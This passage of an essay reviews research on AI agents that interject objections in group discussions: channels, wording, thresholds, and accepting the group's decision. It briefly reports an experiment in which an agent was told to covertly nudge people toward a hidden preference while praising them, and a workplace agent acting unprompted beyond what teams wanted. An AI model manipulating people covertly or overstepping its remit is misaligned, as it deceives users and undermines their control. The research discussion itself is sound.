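Agarwal's method, Refute-or-Promote, also assigns agents to oppose, but they argue against a possible fault before it is reported to anyone outside. In the first stage, one agent argues that the candidate fault is real and two try to disprove it. The candidate fails if either finds a refutation in the code, and about 63% failed here. In the second stage, two agents argue for each remaining candidate and three argue against it, and about 42% failed. The survivors then needed a practical test, and finally a model from a different family criticized them and rejected about five more.

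Agarwal developed these stages during the project and sorted many of the earlier results into them afterward. The finished procedure rejected 25 of 30 candidates on two projects that used it, about the same share as overall.

Ordering an agent to attack makes more sense here than in a group discussion. A refuting agent with nothing useful to contribute wastes some computing time but nobody's attention. The order to attack also isn't enough to get a candidate rejected, because the agent has to point to something in the code. In the case of the missing guarantee, it would have to find a clause that provides the guarantee.

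Agreement among agents does not prove that a flaw is real. More than 80 agents, not only the ten reviewers, believed in the imaginary OpenSSL flaw because they all made the same wrong assumption about how the software handles a forged message. Several agents also agreed that the C++ standard had a defect, although the review caught that mistake. The supposed defect was a deliberate choice, recorded only in a list of changes between drafts.

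Agents told to refute can also reject real faults. In lcms2, a library for managing color in images, they unanimously dismissed a flaw because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, assigned to look for easier ways to trigger the flaw, found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes. A person had to restore the finding. Agarwal did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many other real flaws the method discarded.

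### When a mandatory objection may be justified

Requiring the agent to find an objection does the least damage when its best objection would almost always pass the threshold anyway. This is most likely in a scheduled review shortly before a choice that the group can't undo. People have already set aside the time, so an objection doesn't interrupt anything, and the group has the most to lose from a bad choice.

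In the database example, removing the 40 person-minutes of interruption lowers the break-even probability from about 4% to about 2%. If the review also made people examine every point, raising the heed rate from 40% to 90%, the break-even probability would fall below 1%. Even a cautious agent can often find an objection that is more likely than that to be right.

The group should ask for "the strongest case against signing", knowing that the agent will provide one however good the contract is. Nobody should then take the existence of an objection as a warning, and the agent can add that it considers its own case weak. If the contract is sound, the strongest case might be that the weekend schedule is tight, which people could settle in a few minutes.

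A serious review takes more than a remark made on request. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth discusses a firm that requires a counter-memo, for which people spend days working out why a decision is wrong. Although she has doubts about devil's advocates, she considers this close to a substitute for real dissent. The Church did something similar after abolishing its official opponent. It invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her sainthood. Hitchens believed what he argued, although the Church judged it irrelevant.

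The group should also invite any member with real doubts to speak, since the experiment on losing investments found that adding a devil's advocate helped when people already disagreed. The Church also turned to a sincere critic after it abolished its official devil's advocate. It invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her sainthood, though it judged his argument irrelevant.

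The instruction should stop applying when the review ends. If someone writes "be as harsh as you can about this contract", the agent may save a note that the group likes harsh criticism and then find faults in sound plans for months. Writing "for this contract only" in the note may not be enough, because Liang and colleagues found in other experiments that agents also overgeneralized from full transcripts, which preserved the original context. The safest course is to run the review in a separate session and keep the request out of the agent's long-term memory.

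## Delivering an objection and accepting the group's decision

An objection worth raising can still fail because of how the agent delivers it. The agent has to choose a channel, which determines how many people it interrupts, and word the objection so that they can check it. If the group goes ahead anyway, the agent has to know when to stop objecting.

### How the channel changes the cost

Quieter channels tend to lower both c, the cost of the interruption, and h, the heed rate.

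| Channel | Whose attention it takes | How it can fail | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken interjection | Everyone's, at once | People resent it or talk over it | Somebody is about to commit the group |
| Raised hand | Everyone's, once someone calls on the agent | Nobody calls on it in time | The group has a few minutes left |
| Group chat message | Each reader's, when they look | It scrolls out of sight | The decision is hours away |
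| Private note | One person's | The recipient keeps it to themselves | One person can settle the doubt |
| Entry in a list | Nobody's until the review | The group decides without opening the list | A review will come before the decision |

Suppose the agent sends its objection privately to one of the five people instead of the whole channel. Reading it takes that person eight minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The person may not pass it on, so suppose also that the heed rate halves to 20%. With p at 0.6 and n at 0.5, the private message is better for faults that would waste between about three and 13 hours, and the group message is better for anything larger. For the missing guarantee, at 200 hours, the private message has a net value of about 12 hours and the group message about 23. The agent can also ask the lawyer privately, then post in the channel if the lawyer hasn't answered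 by a set time before the signing.

Private notes can also spare people embarrassment. *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, by Do, Kong and colleagues, studied an agent that encouraged quiet members of a group chat to contribute. People found the agent's private messages less intrusive and embarrassing than its public ones. An agent can also post in a thread, which Microsoft (2026) recommends to developers of Teams agents because it keeps the discussion out of the main channel. But if the agent posts an objection there, the people approving the plan in the main channel may never open the thread.

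In a live meeting, raising a hand is a compromise between interrupting and staying silent. Of the 23 people who tried *Jarvis* in Zoom meetings, ten preferred it to raise a hand, five preferred it to speak directly, and eight said it depended. They rated it 3.57 out of 5 for not being intrusive when it spoke directly and 4.70 when it raised a hand. Everyone tried direct speech first, so familiarity may explain some of the difference. Nine of the 164 interventions Jarvis prepared expired because nobody called on it within 60 seconds. If nobody calls on an agent with a serious objection, it should post the objection in the chat.

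Participants agreed much more about evidence, and 21 of the 23 wanted the cited source on screen. When Jarvis began showing the page and marking the passage, their ratings of how well they could check an answer rose from 2.26 to 4.65, and their ratings of how much they trusted it rose from 2.48 to 4.74. The number who said they had looked at the source rose from eight to 18. The source matched the claim in 84 of 87 cases, so the extra trust was mostly deserved. But some people trusted the answers without looking at the source, and would have done so even if the page had been wrong.

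Nine participants said they would not want Jarvis in formal or high-stakes settings such as presentations, interviews and large meetings. Groups often commit to decisions in such meetings, so an agent may do better to send its objections to the organizer beforehand than to raise them during the meeting.

### What people wanted to adjust

*Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent called Koala in Slack with 18 IBM employees. Six groups of three colleagues brainstormed for three minutes without Koala, then with a version that replied only when addressed, then with a proactive version that decided when to contribute. Koala supplied 73% of the ideas in the sessions it joined and a third of the ideas that groups chose as their best. Nobody preferred to work without it, but 13 of the 18 preferred the version that waited to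 be addressed.

People complained that the proactive Koala wrote too much, too often and too soon. One compared it to "a pedantic student". They wanted it to let humans answer first, or to offer its ideas before posting them. Some tried to control it by typing instructions such as "koala - leave the rest to us, ok?" One said they might have chosen the proactive version if they could have switched it off for a while.

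The researchers then built Koala II, with settings that any member could change at any time. Members could make it proactive or reactive, choose whether it replied in the channel or a thread, and have it shorten long messages. They could also choose whether Koala had to rate a contribution at least 50, 75 or 90 out of 100 before posting it. Fourteen of the original participants returned nine months later. They found the controls very useful, and said Koala II's messages were better timed and stayed on topic. But Koala II also had a newer model and new instructions, so the controls may explain only part of the improvement.

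People do not always use the controls they ask for. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs of people who knew each other hold video discussions with a speaking agent called Lisa. Each pair tried three arrangements:

- **Roundtable:** Lisa sat at the table and could speak during a lull.
- **Peripheral:** Lisa stayed at the edge and could only raise a hand until someone invited it in. Either person could send it out again.
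- **Breakout:** Lisa was absent from the main call, and each person could consult it in a private room.

Most participants ranked the peripheral arrangement first. But once they had invited Lisa in, most pairs kept it in for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly frustrated them. Sending it out could mean negotiating with a partner (one asked, "Why'd you kick her out?"), and people often gave way to avoid friction. An objecting agent could remove the need for this negotiation by withdrawing on its own as soon as somebody has answered its point.

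The experiment also showed a danger of private notes. The researchers had given Lisa a hidden preference on each topic and told it to nudge people that way. When Lisa was in the shared call, one person's skepticism often prompted the other to question it too. In private rooms, people rarely argued with Lisa, and they didn't notice its influence because it mixed its suggestions with praise for their own ideas. They also tended to report back only what supported their side. A private objection therefore lets one person control what everyone else hears. If the fault is serious and the recipient doesn't raise it with the group, the agent should do so itself.

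Asking permission may not make people more willing to listen. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a virtual co-host meant to make meetings more inclusive. People preferred it to ask before intervening, but they explained away its criticism. A developer who measures only how comfortable people are with an agent could easily conclude, wrongly, that they heed what it says.

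### Which unprompted acts teams welcomed

Brainstorming sessions and staged discussions last minutes, whereas a workplace agent may stay with a team for months. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, describes Team Agent, which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It followed chats and documents, and could post comments, file bugs and message people without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams and deliberately included both admirers and critics, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

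| What Team Agent did unprompted | How people took it |
|---|---|
| Left comments calling differences between versions of a document contradictions | It took developers away from their work for a morning |
| Tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs | It added noise |
| Posted a link to an unfinished poster | The owner had not wanted anyone to see it yet |
| Privately criticized the tone of a sarcastic joke | It alarmed people and made some guarded in the chat |
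| Offered to arrange a meeting during a healthy debate | It interrupted, and people had to turn the meeting down |
| Suggested a meeting to end a long back-and-forth | Welcome |
| Asked two people dominating a 1,500-person channel to use a thread | Welcome |
| Told someone privately that their work had drifted from the team's plan | Welcome |
| Found a bug by a route no person would have tried | Welcome |

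The comments about contradictions are the closest in the study to objections. The quotations in each were probably accurate, but a later draft is supposed to differ from an earlier one. Before objecting that two documents contradict each other, an agent has to check whether both are still in force.

Suggesting a meeting annoyed one team and pleased another. An agent can tell from the number of messages that an exchange is long, but not whether people are making progress. The message about drifting work had a firmer basis because the agent could point to a plan the team had already agreed on. The message about the joke judged a person's manner, which the agent could not check against any document. An agent should therefore limit its objections to claims and plans.

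Some of the damage continued after the mistake. One participant began ignoring Team Agent early on after learning "not to trust it". Others moved sensitive conversations to chats it could not read, which would deprive an agent of the information it needs to judge whether its objection is new to the group. Another noticed that when the agent replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was handling the request and stopped responding. An objection can cause the same confusion, so the agent should say that nobody has checked the point yet.

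One participant said that a good program manager calls out colleagues' bad reasoning, and wanted the agent to do the same. But several thought the agent should first earn the freedom to act unasked by doing small tasks well. This could mean that it objects only to errors it can prove from a document until the group has seen it get several right.

### Writing the objection

An objection is easier to check if it covers five things: the claim in dispute, the evidence, the consequence, the agent's confidence, and what would settle the matter. In the version of the database example where the contents page lists a Schedule 3 that the agent has not seen, it might write:

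> The plan assumes you can get your customer records back if you leave this supplier. I found no guarantee of that in the main contract (version of March 3). The contents page lists "Schedule 3: Exit arrangements", which I don't have. If the guarantee is missing, you might have to rebuild the records, which could take 1,000 hours. I think there is about a 20% chance that it's missing. As far as I know, nobody has checked Schedule 3, which would settle it. Could someone check it before you sign?

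The claim comes first so that anyone who knows it is correct can stop reading and say so. The agent describes its search instead of asserting that no guarantee exists, because it might have missed one. The version date helps people spot an outdated copy. The last request is small, and either answer will be useful.

People might reasonably dismiss a warning that is 80% likely to be wrong unless the agent also explains what would happen if it were right. The agent should state its confidence too, because people might otherwise delay the signing for a week. It should base the 20% on its past record wherever possible, since models' own estimates are often too high.

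The full message would take too long to say aloud. The agent could say, "The main contract doesn't guarantee you'll get your data back, and I haven't seen Schedule 3. Can someone check it before you sign?" It can put the rest in the chat.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

A developer's instructions build on the behavior the model learned in training, and the two companies have published how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses the document in training. According to the January 2026 text, Claude should share relevant information by default. It should point out when a course of action seems mistaken, but respect the final decision of the people it is working for. It should not flatter them or tell them what they want to hear. Amanda Askell, the constitution's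 main author, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling someone a hard truth without harshness is a way of caring for them.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly say that a model should voice concerns when a request conflicts with the user's broader goals, then respect the user's decision. The model should also give honest criticism of people's work and keep its factual answers the same whatever the user seems to believe.

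These principles support pointing out the missing guarantee and accepting the group's answer. They don't settle how likely or serious a fault must be before a model interrupts five people who haven't asked for its opinion. Respecting a decision is also harder when more than one person makes it. Under the constitution, users may have authority over different matters, such as a project's design and its budget. By that reasoning, the engineer who chose the supplier can't overrule an objection about legal terms on the lawyer's behalf.

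### Agreeing to please and disagreeing to impress

A group learns little about the plan from an agent that agrees just to please them, because it tells them what they already think. They also learn little from an agent that disagrees just to seem independent, because its objections depend on how it wants to appear.

The pressure to agree is harder to see in a group than in a private chat, because the agent may side with whoever talks most. Johnson and colleagues gave one person in each pair a strong preference and the other a flexible one. Lisa tended to affirm the person with the strong preference, whose views took up more of the conversation. Some of those people noticed and softened their position so that their partner would not feel outnumbered. An agent should not rely on people to do this. A developer can test for the problem by giving the agent the same plan several times and changing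 only who supports it and how warmly. The agent's estimate of the probability that the plan is faulty should stay the same unless the supporters know something relevant. For example, it should treat the lawyer's approval as evidence about the contract, but not the enthusiasm of four people who haven't read it.

User ratings are a poor way to choose between a challenging agent and an agreeable one. *Out of sync* (2026) followed students who worked for five weeks with an AI teammate that either challenged their thinking or supported and included them. Students rated the supportive agent less helpful throughout, but the teams that worked with it started out rating their collaboration lower than the other teams did and ended up rating it higher. These ratings are students' impressions and don't measure the quality of the teams' work. Even so, a developer who tuned the agent after one session,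 or on helpfulness alone, could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the teams.

When the agent finds no fault, adding a token criticism to seem balanced would bring back the mandatory objection in a milder form.

### After the group says no

Suppose the five people read the objection, and one replies that the supplier is reputable and the group will go ahead. The agent should normally accept this, record the exchange and stop objecting, because repeating a point the group already knows adds no information.

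The figures from the example support this rule, but only narrowly. Suppose p is still 20% and a repetition has a 5% chance of changing the group's mind if the fault is real. The repetition has an expected benefit of two hours and uses up an hour and 20 minutes, for a net gain of 40 minutes. If nagging made the group just one percentage point less likely to heed the agent, the losses on the next two well-supported objections of the same size would outweigh that gain.

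The agent should first make sure that the group has rejected the point. If nobody replied, people may have missed the message, and one reminder before the decision is reasonable. If people misunderstood it, perhaps by replying about the notice period instead of the return of the data, the agent can correct them once. Neither message reopens a decision, because the group has not yet made one about the return of the data.

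The record should include the objection, the group's reason for rejecting it, who decided, and what would justify raising it again. In the channel, the agent only needs to write, "Understood. I'll raise this again only if Schedule 3 turns out not to cover it, or before you delete your own copy of the data." People can then object to those conditions while they still remember the discussion.

New evidence justifies reopening the question only if it changes the probability. If the supplier sends Schedule 3 and it contains nothing about returning data, p rises from 20% to nearly 100%, and the agent should speak at once. A more persuasive wording of the original doubt doesn't count as new evidence. Higher stakes can also justify reopening the question, even without new evidence. The group may have accepted the risk for a one-month trial without accepting it for every customer record the company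 holds.

Under this rule, the agent may give up on a correct warning. Groups reject correct objections, sometimes because the first person to answer is confident, and an agent trained to respect decisions may mistake that person's reply for the group's decision. Two exceptions reduce this risk. If the potential loss is very large or the group can't undo the decision, the agent should send one final reminder just before the group commits. If the person who will sign was not in the discussion, the agent should tell them about the open question. In the example, it might write, "The team discussed the return of the data on Tuesday and chose to go ahead without checking Schedule 3." This message reports the decision fairly without trying to reverse it.

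After that, the agent should stop objecting. It should not delay the paperwork, exaggerate the risk or recruit allies one by one. Claude's constitution allows the model to propose alternatives, ask for further authorization or decline to take part, but not to resist through deception or sabotage. Declining might be right if the plan would seriously harm customers, who have no vote in the channel. The company should name someone in advance, such as a data protection officer, whom the agent may contact in such cases.

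The agent should also accept the rejection gracefully. In the Google study, an engineering lead told Team Agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking, and it replied privately that it would rather receive such feedback in private. The lead was impressed, but an overruled agent should not send a similar reply, because it would give people another message to answer and turn their attention from the contract to the agent.

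### Who sets the threshold

Products differ on who can set how readily an agent speaks. Any member of a channel could change Koala II's settings. Guru, which sells an agent that answers questions in Slack, leaves the choice to administrators. Its *Tune how your Slack agent joins the conversation channel by channel* states, "Regular users do not configure anything."

If anyone can change the agent's setting, whoever changes it last overrules the rest. One user of Team Agent compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Giving administrators control of the setting can prevent this, but they may not notice that the agent has become a nuisance. Imposing an agent on a group can also prejudice people against it. Another user felt that Team Agent had been "thrust upon us" and judged everything it did in that light.

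If members disagree, they can each name the smallest loss worth an interruption, and the agent can use the median. If five people answer 2, 5, 10, 20 and 100 hours, the agent would interrupt for faults that would lose the group ten hours or more, and the person who said 100 could not raise that threshold by saying 1,000. Asking privately would also avoid the awkwardness that kept participants in Johnson and colleagues' study from sending Lisa away. Whatever the group decides, each person should keep control over the private messages they receive. Team Agent could message only people on an approved list, but one participant did not remember anyone agreeing to the list, so the agent should ask each person directly.

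A median handles rare disasters poorly, because three people who dislike interruptions could block a warning about the customer records. The company can therefore limit how far any channel may restrict interruptions, for example by always allowing one message about a large loss that the group can't undo.

A manager may have good reason to want the agent to stay silent, for example because the discussion is delicate, the agent has been wrong too often, or the manager is accountable for the plan. The manager should be able to restrict what the agent comments on, when, and in which channels. But managers own many of the plans an agent would criticize, and they have an interest in avoiding objections in front of their staff. A reasonable compromise is to let the manager redirect serious objections to a private channel, provided that the objections also reach somebody who does not own the plan.

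If the manager turns the agent off entirely, the agent should obey and the channel should show that it is off. One of Team Agent's users told it to respond less and it agreed, but the user could not see what had changed in its memory. A visible setting avoids that uncertainty. It also keeps the five people from signing the contract, thinking that the agent has read it and found nothing wrong.

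## What experiments show about groups' decisions

An agent that objects well should help groups make better decisions, but most experiments measure what people thought of the agent rather than what they decided. Two experiments from November 2026 checked decisions against a correct answer. In both, an AI agent that spoke without being asked improved results on at least one task, although objections were only part of what it contributed. Other experiments tested AI that disagreed with people more regularly or took part as a teammate, and some found harm.

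### A facilitator for hiring decisions

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task like Stasser and Titus's. Each group had to pick one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, rated average, good or exceptional. All three members saw the same four attributes, and each saw two more that the others could not.

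Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the highest number of exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four and the others had three each, but only one of A's four was visible to everyone. Before the discussion, one member's information therefore favored A, another's B and the third's C. The groups chatted by text for at least five minutes and then voted. A decision counted as correct only if all three members chose A, and each then earned a bonus.

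A third of the groups had no AI. Another third had a facilitator, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, that posted to the whole group. In the rest, each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. The facilitators could send three types of message.

| Message | What it does | What raises its score | What lowers its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Lists the ratings mentioned so far | People discuss several things at once or ask what they have covered | There was a summary recently |
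| Nudge | Asks a quiet member to contribute | Someone has been silent for eight to ten messages or has named no specific attribute | Everyone has contributed recently |
| Devil's advocate | Argues for a rival to the group's favorite | Members agree quickly without exploring alternatives | Members already disagree, or nobody has proposed a choice |

The system checked the chat every ten seconds. If there was a new message, GPT-5 scored each type of intervention from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. The instructions defined 80–100 as a strong need, 60–70 as moderate, 40–50 as neutral and 10–30 as counterproductive. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that type in under 75 words. If somebody posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and scored the conversation again. This check could have prevented some of Jarvis's late repetitions.

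The facilitator knew the candidates' ratings only from what members typed, so it could not supply a missing fact. In the database example, it might get the lawyer to speak, but it could not notice the missing guarantee if nobody had read the contract. However, the instructions for the public version listed which member had information about which attributes, an advantage that an agent in a real discussion would rarely have.

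Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With a facilitator who sent private messages, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and the result was the same with public messages. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with each type of facilitator runs from about 42% to 70%, so the identical results do not show that private and public messages work equally well.

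The public facilitator seems to have helped partly by bringing out hidden facts. Groups that had it mentioned an average of 2.3 of candidate A's privately held attributes, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, and their difference from the groups without AI could be due to chance. They did, however, spend less of their discussion repeating facts everyone already had.

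Both types of facilitator also made agreement more common. Members sent about 60% more messages endorsing a choice, and unanimous votes became more likely. Because only unanimous votes could count as correct, an agent that merely helped groups agree might have raised the score. Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had seen enough by the end of the discussion to put A ahead. Combining their categories gives these shares of correct decisions:

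| Members who had seen enough to put A ahead | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Public facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 | 15 of 33 | 10 of 23 |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 | 11 of 13 | 16 of 23 |

Groups with private facilitators made 11 more correct decisions than groups without AI, and nine of those 11 came from groups in which at most one member had seen enough of the facts to identify the right candidate. In some of these groups, two members may have sensibly followed a third who had the better argument. Others may have agreed on the right candidate by luck. The public facilitator's gain came more from groups in which several members had the facts, which is better evidence that it improved their reasoning.

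### Why the effect of the objections is unknown

Nearly every participant with an AI facilitator received a summary. In the public version, 76% also received a devil's-advocate message and 59% saw a nudge. In the private version, the shares were 56% and 22%. The experiment compared the full set of messages with no AI, so the gain could have come entirely from the summaries or entirely from the objections.

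A comparison of groups with and without an objection would not show how objections affect decisions, because the facilitator objected when members agreed quickly. If the groups that heard objections decided badly, the cause could be their haste rather than the objection.

A fair test would randomly assign some groups to the full facilitator and others to the same facilitator without its devil's advocate. If objections accounted for half of the 24-point gain, the test would need about 270 groups in each condition, or about 1,600 people, for an 80% chance of detecting their effect. The study by Córdova and colleagues had 414 people.

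The devil's-advocate messages also differ from the objections an agent would raise after finding a fault. The facilitator argued for a rival candidate because people had agreed quickly, whether or not it had reason to think they were wrong. If a group had correctly settled on A, the facilitator argued for a worse candidate. The published results do not show how often this happened or whether it changed anyone's vote.

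The task may also have been easier than the situations in which a group most needs an objection. Each member started with information favoring a different candidate, so there was usually some real disagreement. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, by contrast, the shared information pushed everyone toward the same weaker candidates. Córdova and colleagues suggest a future study that gives all members the same wrong preference, which would be closer to five people who all agree to approve a bad contract. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an AI facilitator got groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions.

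Participants rated the public facilitator higher than the private ones on all eight survey questions, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in how much participants felt they were collaborating with the facilitator. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member got different messages. Participants in Do and colleagues' study had preferred private messages, perhaps because a public message urging someone to speak is more embarrassing than a public summary.

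### An agent that looked up baseball facts

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that could supply facts nobody in the group had. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, which makes the agent and the chat platform, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The study covered 34 Major League games, and groups of four or five baseball fans had four and a half minutes to discuss each forecast. For some games, the groups predicted which team would win and by roughly how much. For others, they predicted whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure. Half the groups had the agent, called Scout, for each question, and the groups swapped for the next one, so the researchers could compare the same group with and without Scout.

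Scout looked for factual questions that members could not answer, claims that conflicted with known evidence, and gaps that more information could fill. It then searched the web and posted a short message that cited its source. It could raise an urgent point at once, but had to wait to raise a minor one until enough conversation had passed since its last message.

| Forecast | Correct without Scout | Correct with Scout |
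|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 33 of 55 (60.0%) | 42 of 55 (76.4%) |
| Total runs | 22 of 49 (44.9%) | 21 of 51 (41.2%) |

The improvement in picking winners is less certain than it looks. Schumann and colleagues report a p-value of 0.050, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. Their test appears to count only gaps in Scout's favor, since a standard two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 0.10. In addition, several groups forecast each game, so one surprising result could affect many forecasts.

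A finer measure provides stronger evidence. It compared each group's forecast with the actual margin of victory and adjusted for the difficulty of each game. On this measure, Scout reduced the average error in forecasts of winners by 25% (p = 0.006), but it had no reliable effect on forecasts of total runs.

The researchers suspect that Scout helps only people who already know something about the question, because fans were worse at predicting runs even without it. But they could not confirm that Scout's effect differed between the two types of forecast when they analyzed them together. Their explanation is a reasonable guess that another experiment would have to test.

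In the survey after each session, 77% of respondents thought their groups had made their smartest forecasts with Scout. But about half the questions concerned total runs, where Scout gave no measurable help. A group's approval is therefore weak evidence that an agent is improving its decisions.

Scout's messages included background facts as well as challenges, and the researchers did not measure the two separately. In one conversation, a group favored the Boston Red Sox over the San Francisco Giants, partly because it doubted the Giants' pitching. Scout challenged this view with evidence that the Giants' pitcher had done well in recent games. The group moved toward the Giants but still predicted a Boston win by one or two runs, and Boston won by two. Although Scout had argued against a correct choice, its evidence may have helped by making the group less confident of an easy win.

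### AI devil's advocates and junior members

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate in groups that made decisions with help from AI. Later researchers wondered whether such an agent could also protect people who are afraid to disagree.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for groups in which some members have power over others. A member who disagrees with the majority can send the agent a private message. The agent rewords the point and posts it as its own, so the others don't know that a member disagrees. If it receives no private message, the agent produces its own counterargument. It posts about once every eight messages. The paper does not test the design on people.

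Several of the same researchers ran the experiment a year later and reported it in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). They put 96 Korean participants in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favored a safe option, and the junior's favored a bold one. The junior also believed the seniors would decide whether to award a bonus, so disagreeing with them felt risky.

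Each group made one decision without AI and another with it. In half the groups, the agent posted only its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private messages as its own, and only the junior knew this. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The column without AI covers all 24 juniors, and the other columns cover 12 each.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed messages |
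|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's counterarguments made juniors more satisfied but left psychological safety (feeling free to disagree without being punished) about the same. One junior said that when the AI disagreed, they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. Nobody checked whether the AI was right, but this benefit did not depend on it.

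Having the agent relay juniors' views did the opposite of what the designers intended. Several juniors saw the group ignore their argument because it seemed to come from a machine. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to follow the discussion while writing to the agent, then wait for its next turn, and by then the group might have moved on. Some worried about who would be responsible if a reworded message changed the decision.

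This result bears on whether people would treat an AI's objection as sincere. The relayed messages expressed a real member's view, although perhaps not in words that person would have chosen, and some seniors still discounted them. An agent that knows a member has doubts would probably do better to encourage that person to speak, or to pass on the point openly with their permission. Hiding the source can lose the benefit that authentic dissent had in the earlier human experiments.

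Juniors typed about 709 characters on average when the agent could relay their views, compared with 578 without AI and 535 with counterarguments alone. They did not send more messages, and the increase in length was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that relaying made juniors more willing to speak.

Neither version changed the decisions much. Across the experiment, about 80% of the groups' final choices matched the seniors' preference. The options had no correct answer, so the seniors' influence was not necessarily a mistake. But a developer who looked only at the juniors' satisfaction could overestimate how much influence the counterarguments gave them.

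The agent in this experiment also objected at scheduled times, whether or not it had found a fault. Juniors liked that, perhaps because almost any disagreement was useful to someone outnumbered three to one. The seniors' ratings hardly changed. In a 20-minute discussion, the agent would have spoken only a few times, which is not enough to show whether a group would tire of regular objections over several months.

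*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an experiment with 905 people in groups of three, found that contrarian AI teammates reduced psychological safety and the quality of discussion. Participants did not recognize those teammates as AI, whereas Lee and colleagues' participants knew the counterarguments came from an AI, which may have made constant disagreement easier to dismiss and less hurtful.

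### An AI teammate that talked too much

Even an agent that rarely disagrees can damage a discussion by taking up too much of it. Nia Nixon and colleagues tested this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment and its results.

Groups of university students spent about 18 minutes deciding whether to send rescuers up a mountain during a storm to save a stranded climber. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and another 16 had two students and an AI teammate called Clever Lamarr. The AI was built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and was instructed to act as a peer and avoid sounding like a chatbot.

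The AI talked more than either student in all 16 groups. Its messages also contained less new information, and less meaning per turn, than the students' messages. The researchers measured this with software that compares the content of each message with what came before, and used the same method to measure how much students picked up on what their teammates had said.

| Students' average | All-human groups | Groups with the AI |
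|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to teammates | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| Uptake of their points by teammates | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| Sense of belonging | 5.27 | 4.58 |

Students in the AI groups also felt that voice and influence were less equally shared. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after correcting for multiple tests, while the difference in status was clearer. Among the 16 AI groups, students felt less valued where the AI took up more of the conversation. The researchers found no sign that the gaps between the AI groups and the others grew over time, so the harm seems to have begun almost at once.

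Students in the AI groups also had only one human teammate instead of two, so some of the differences could come from having fewer people. Comparing the AI groups with pairs of students who had no AI would help separate this effect from the effect of the AI.

In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026), the consultant Scott Graffius points out that the experiment tested one personality on one small model, and that the researchers never varied how much it talked. They also had no strong measure of decision quality, so the groups with the AI might have decided better or worse than the others.

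Graffius also notes that the AI's messages could be at most 50 tokens long, or roughly 40 words, so it must have dominated by speaking often rather than at length. A word limit such as Jarvis's 25 words would not prevent this, but a limit on the number of interruptions might.

Other studies disagree about whether an AI teammate makes people talk less. Students in Nixon and colleagues' AI groups each contributed less than students in all-human groups, even though they shared the conversation with one fewer human. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, found that a teammate built on GPT-4 dominated discussions with wordy, repetitive messages. But *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found no significant effect on how much learners contributed. Learners sent a median of 10 messages in groups without AI, 12 with a supportive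 AI teammate and 11 with a contrarian one.

Baseball fans also typed as often with Scout as without it. Scout sent 18% of the messages in its groups, about what one participant would send if five or six contributed equally. An agent that raises a few well-chosen objections a month would say far less than Scout or Clever Lamarr, so these results are more a reason for caution about talkative agents than about objections.

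### Simulated negotiations

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to play the group members as well as the agent. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) simulated negotiations based on six training cases from Harvard Law School, such as one between a drug company and a health insurer over a contract. Another model acted as mediator and decided when to step in. After each turn, a third model, GPT-4.1, estimated how much the parties agreed.

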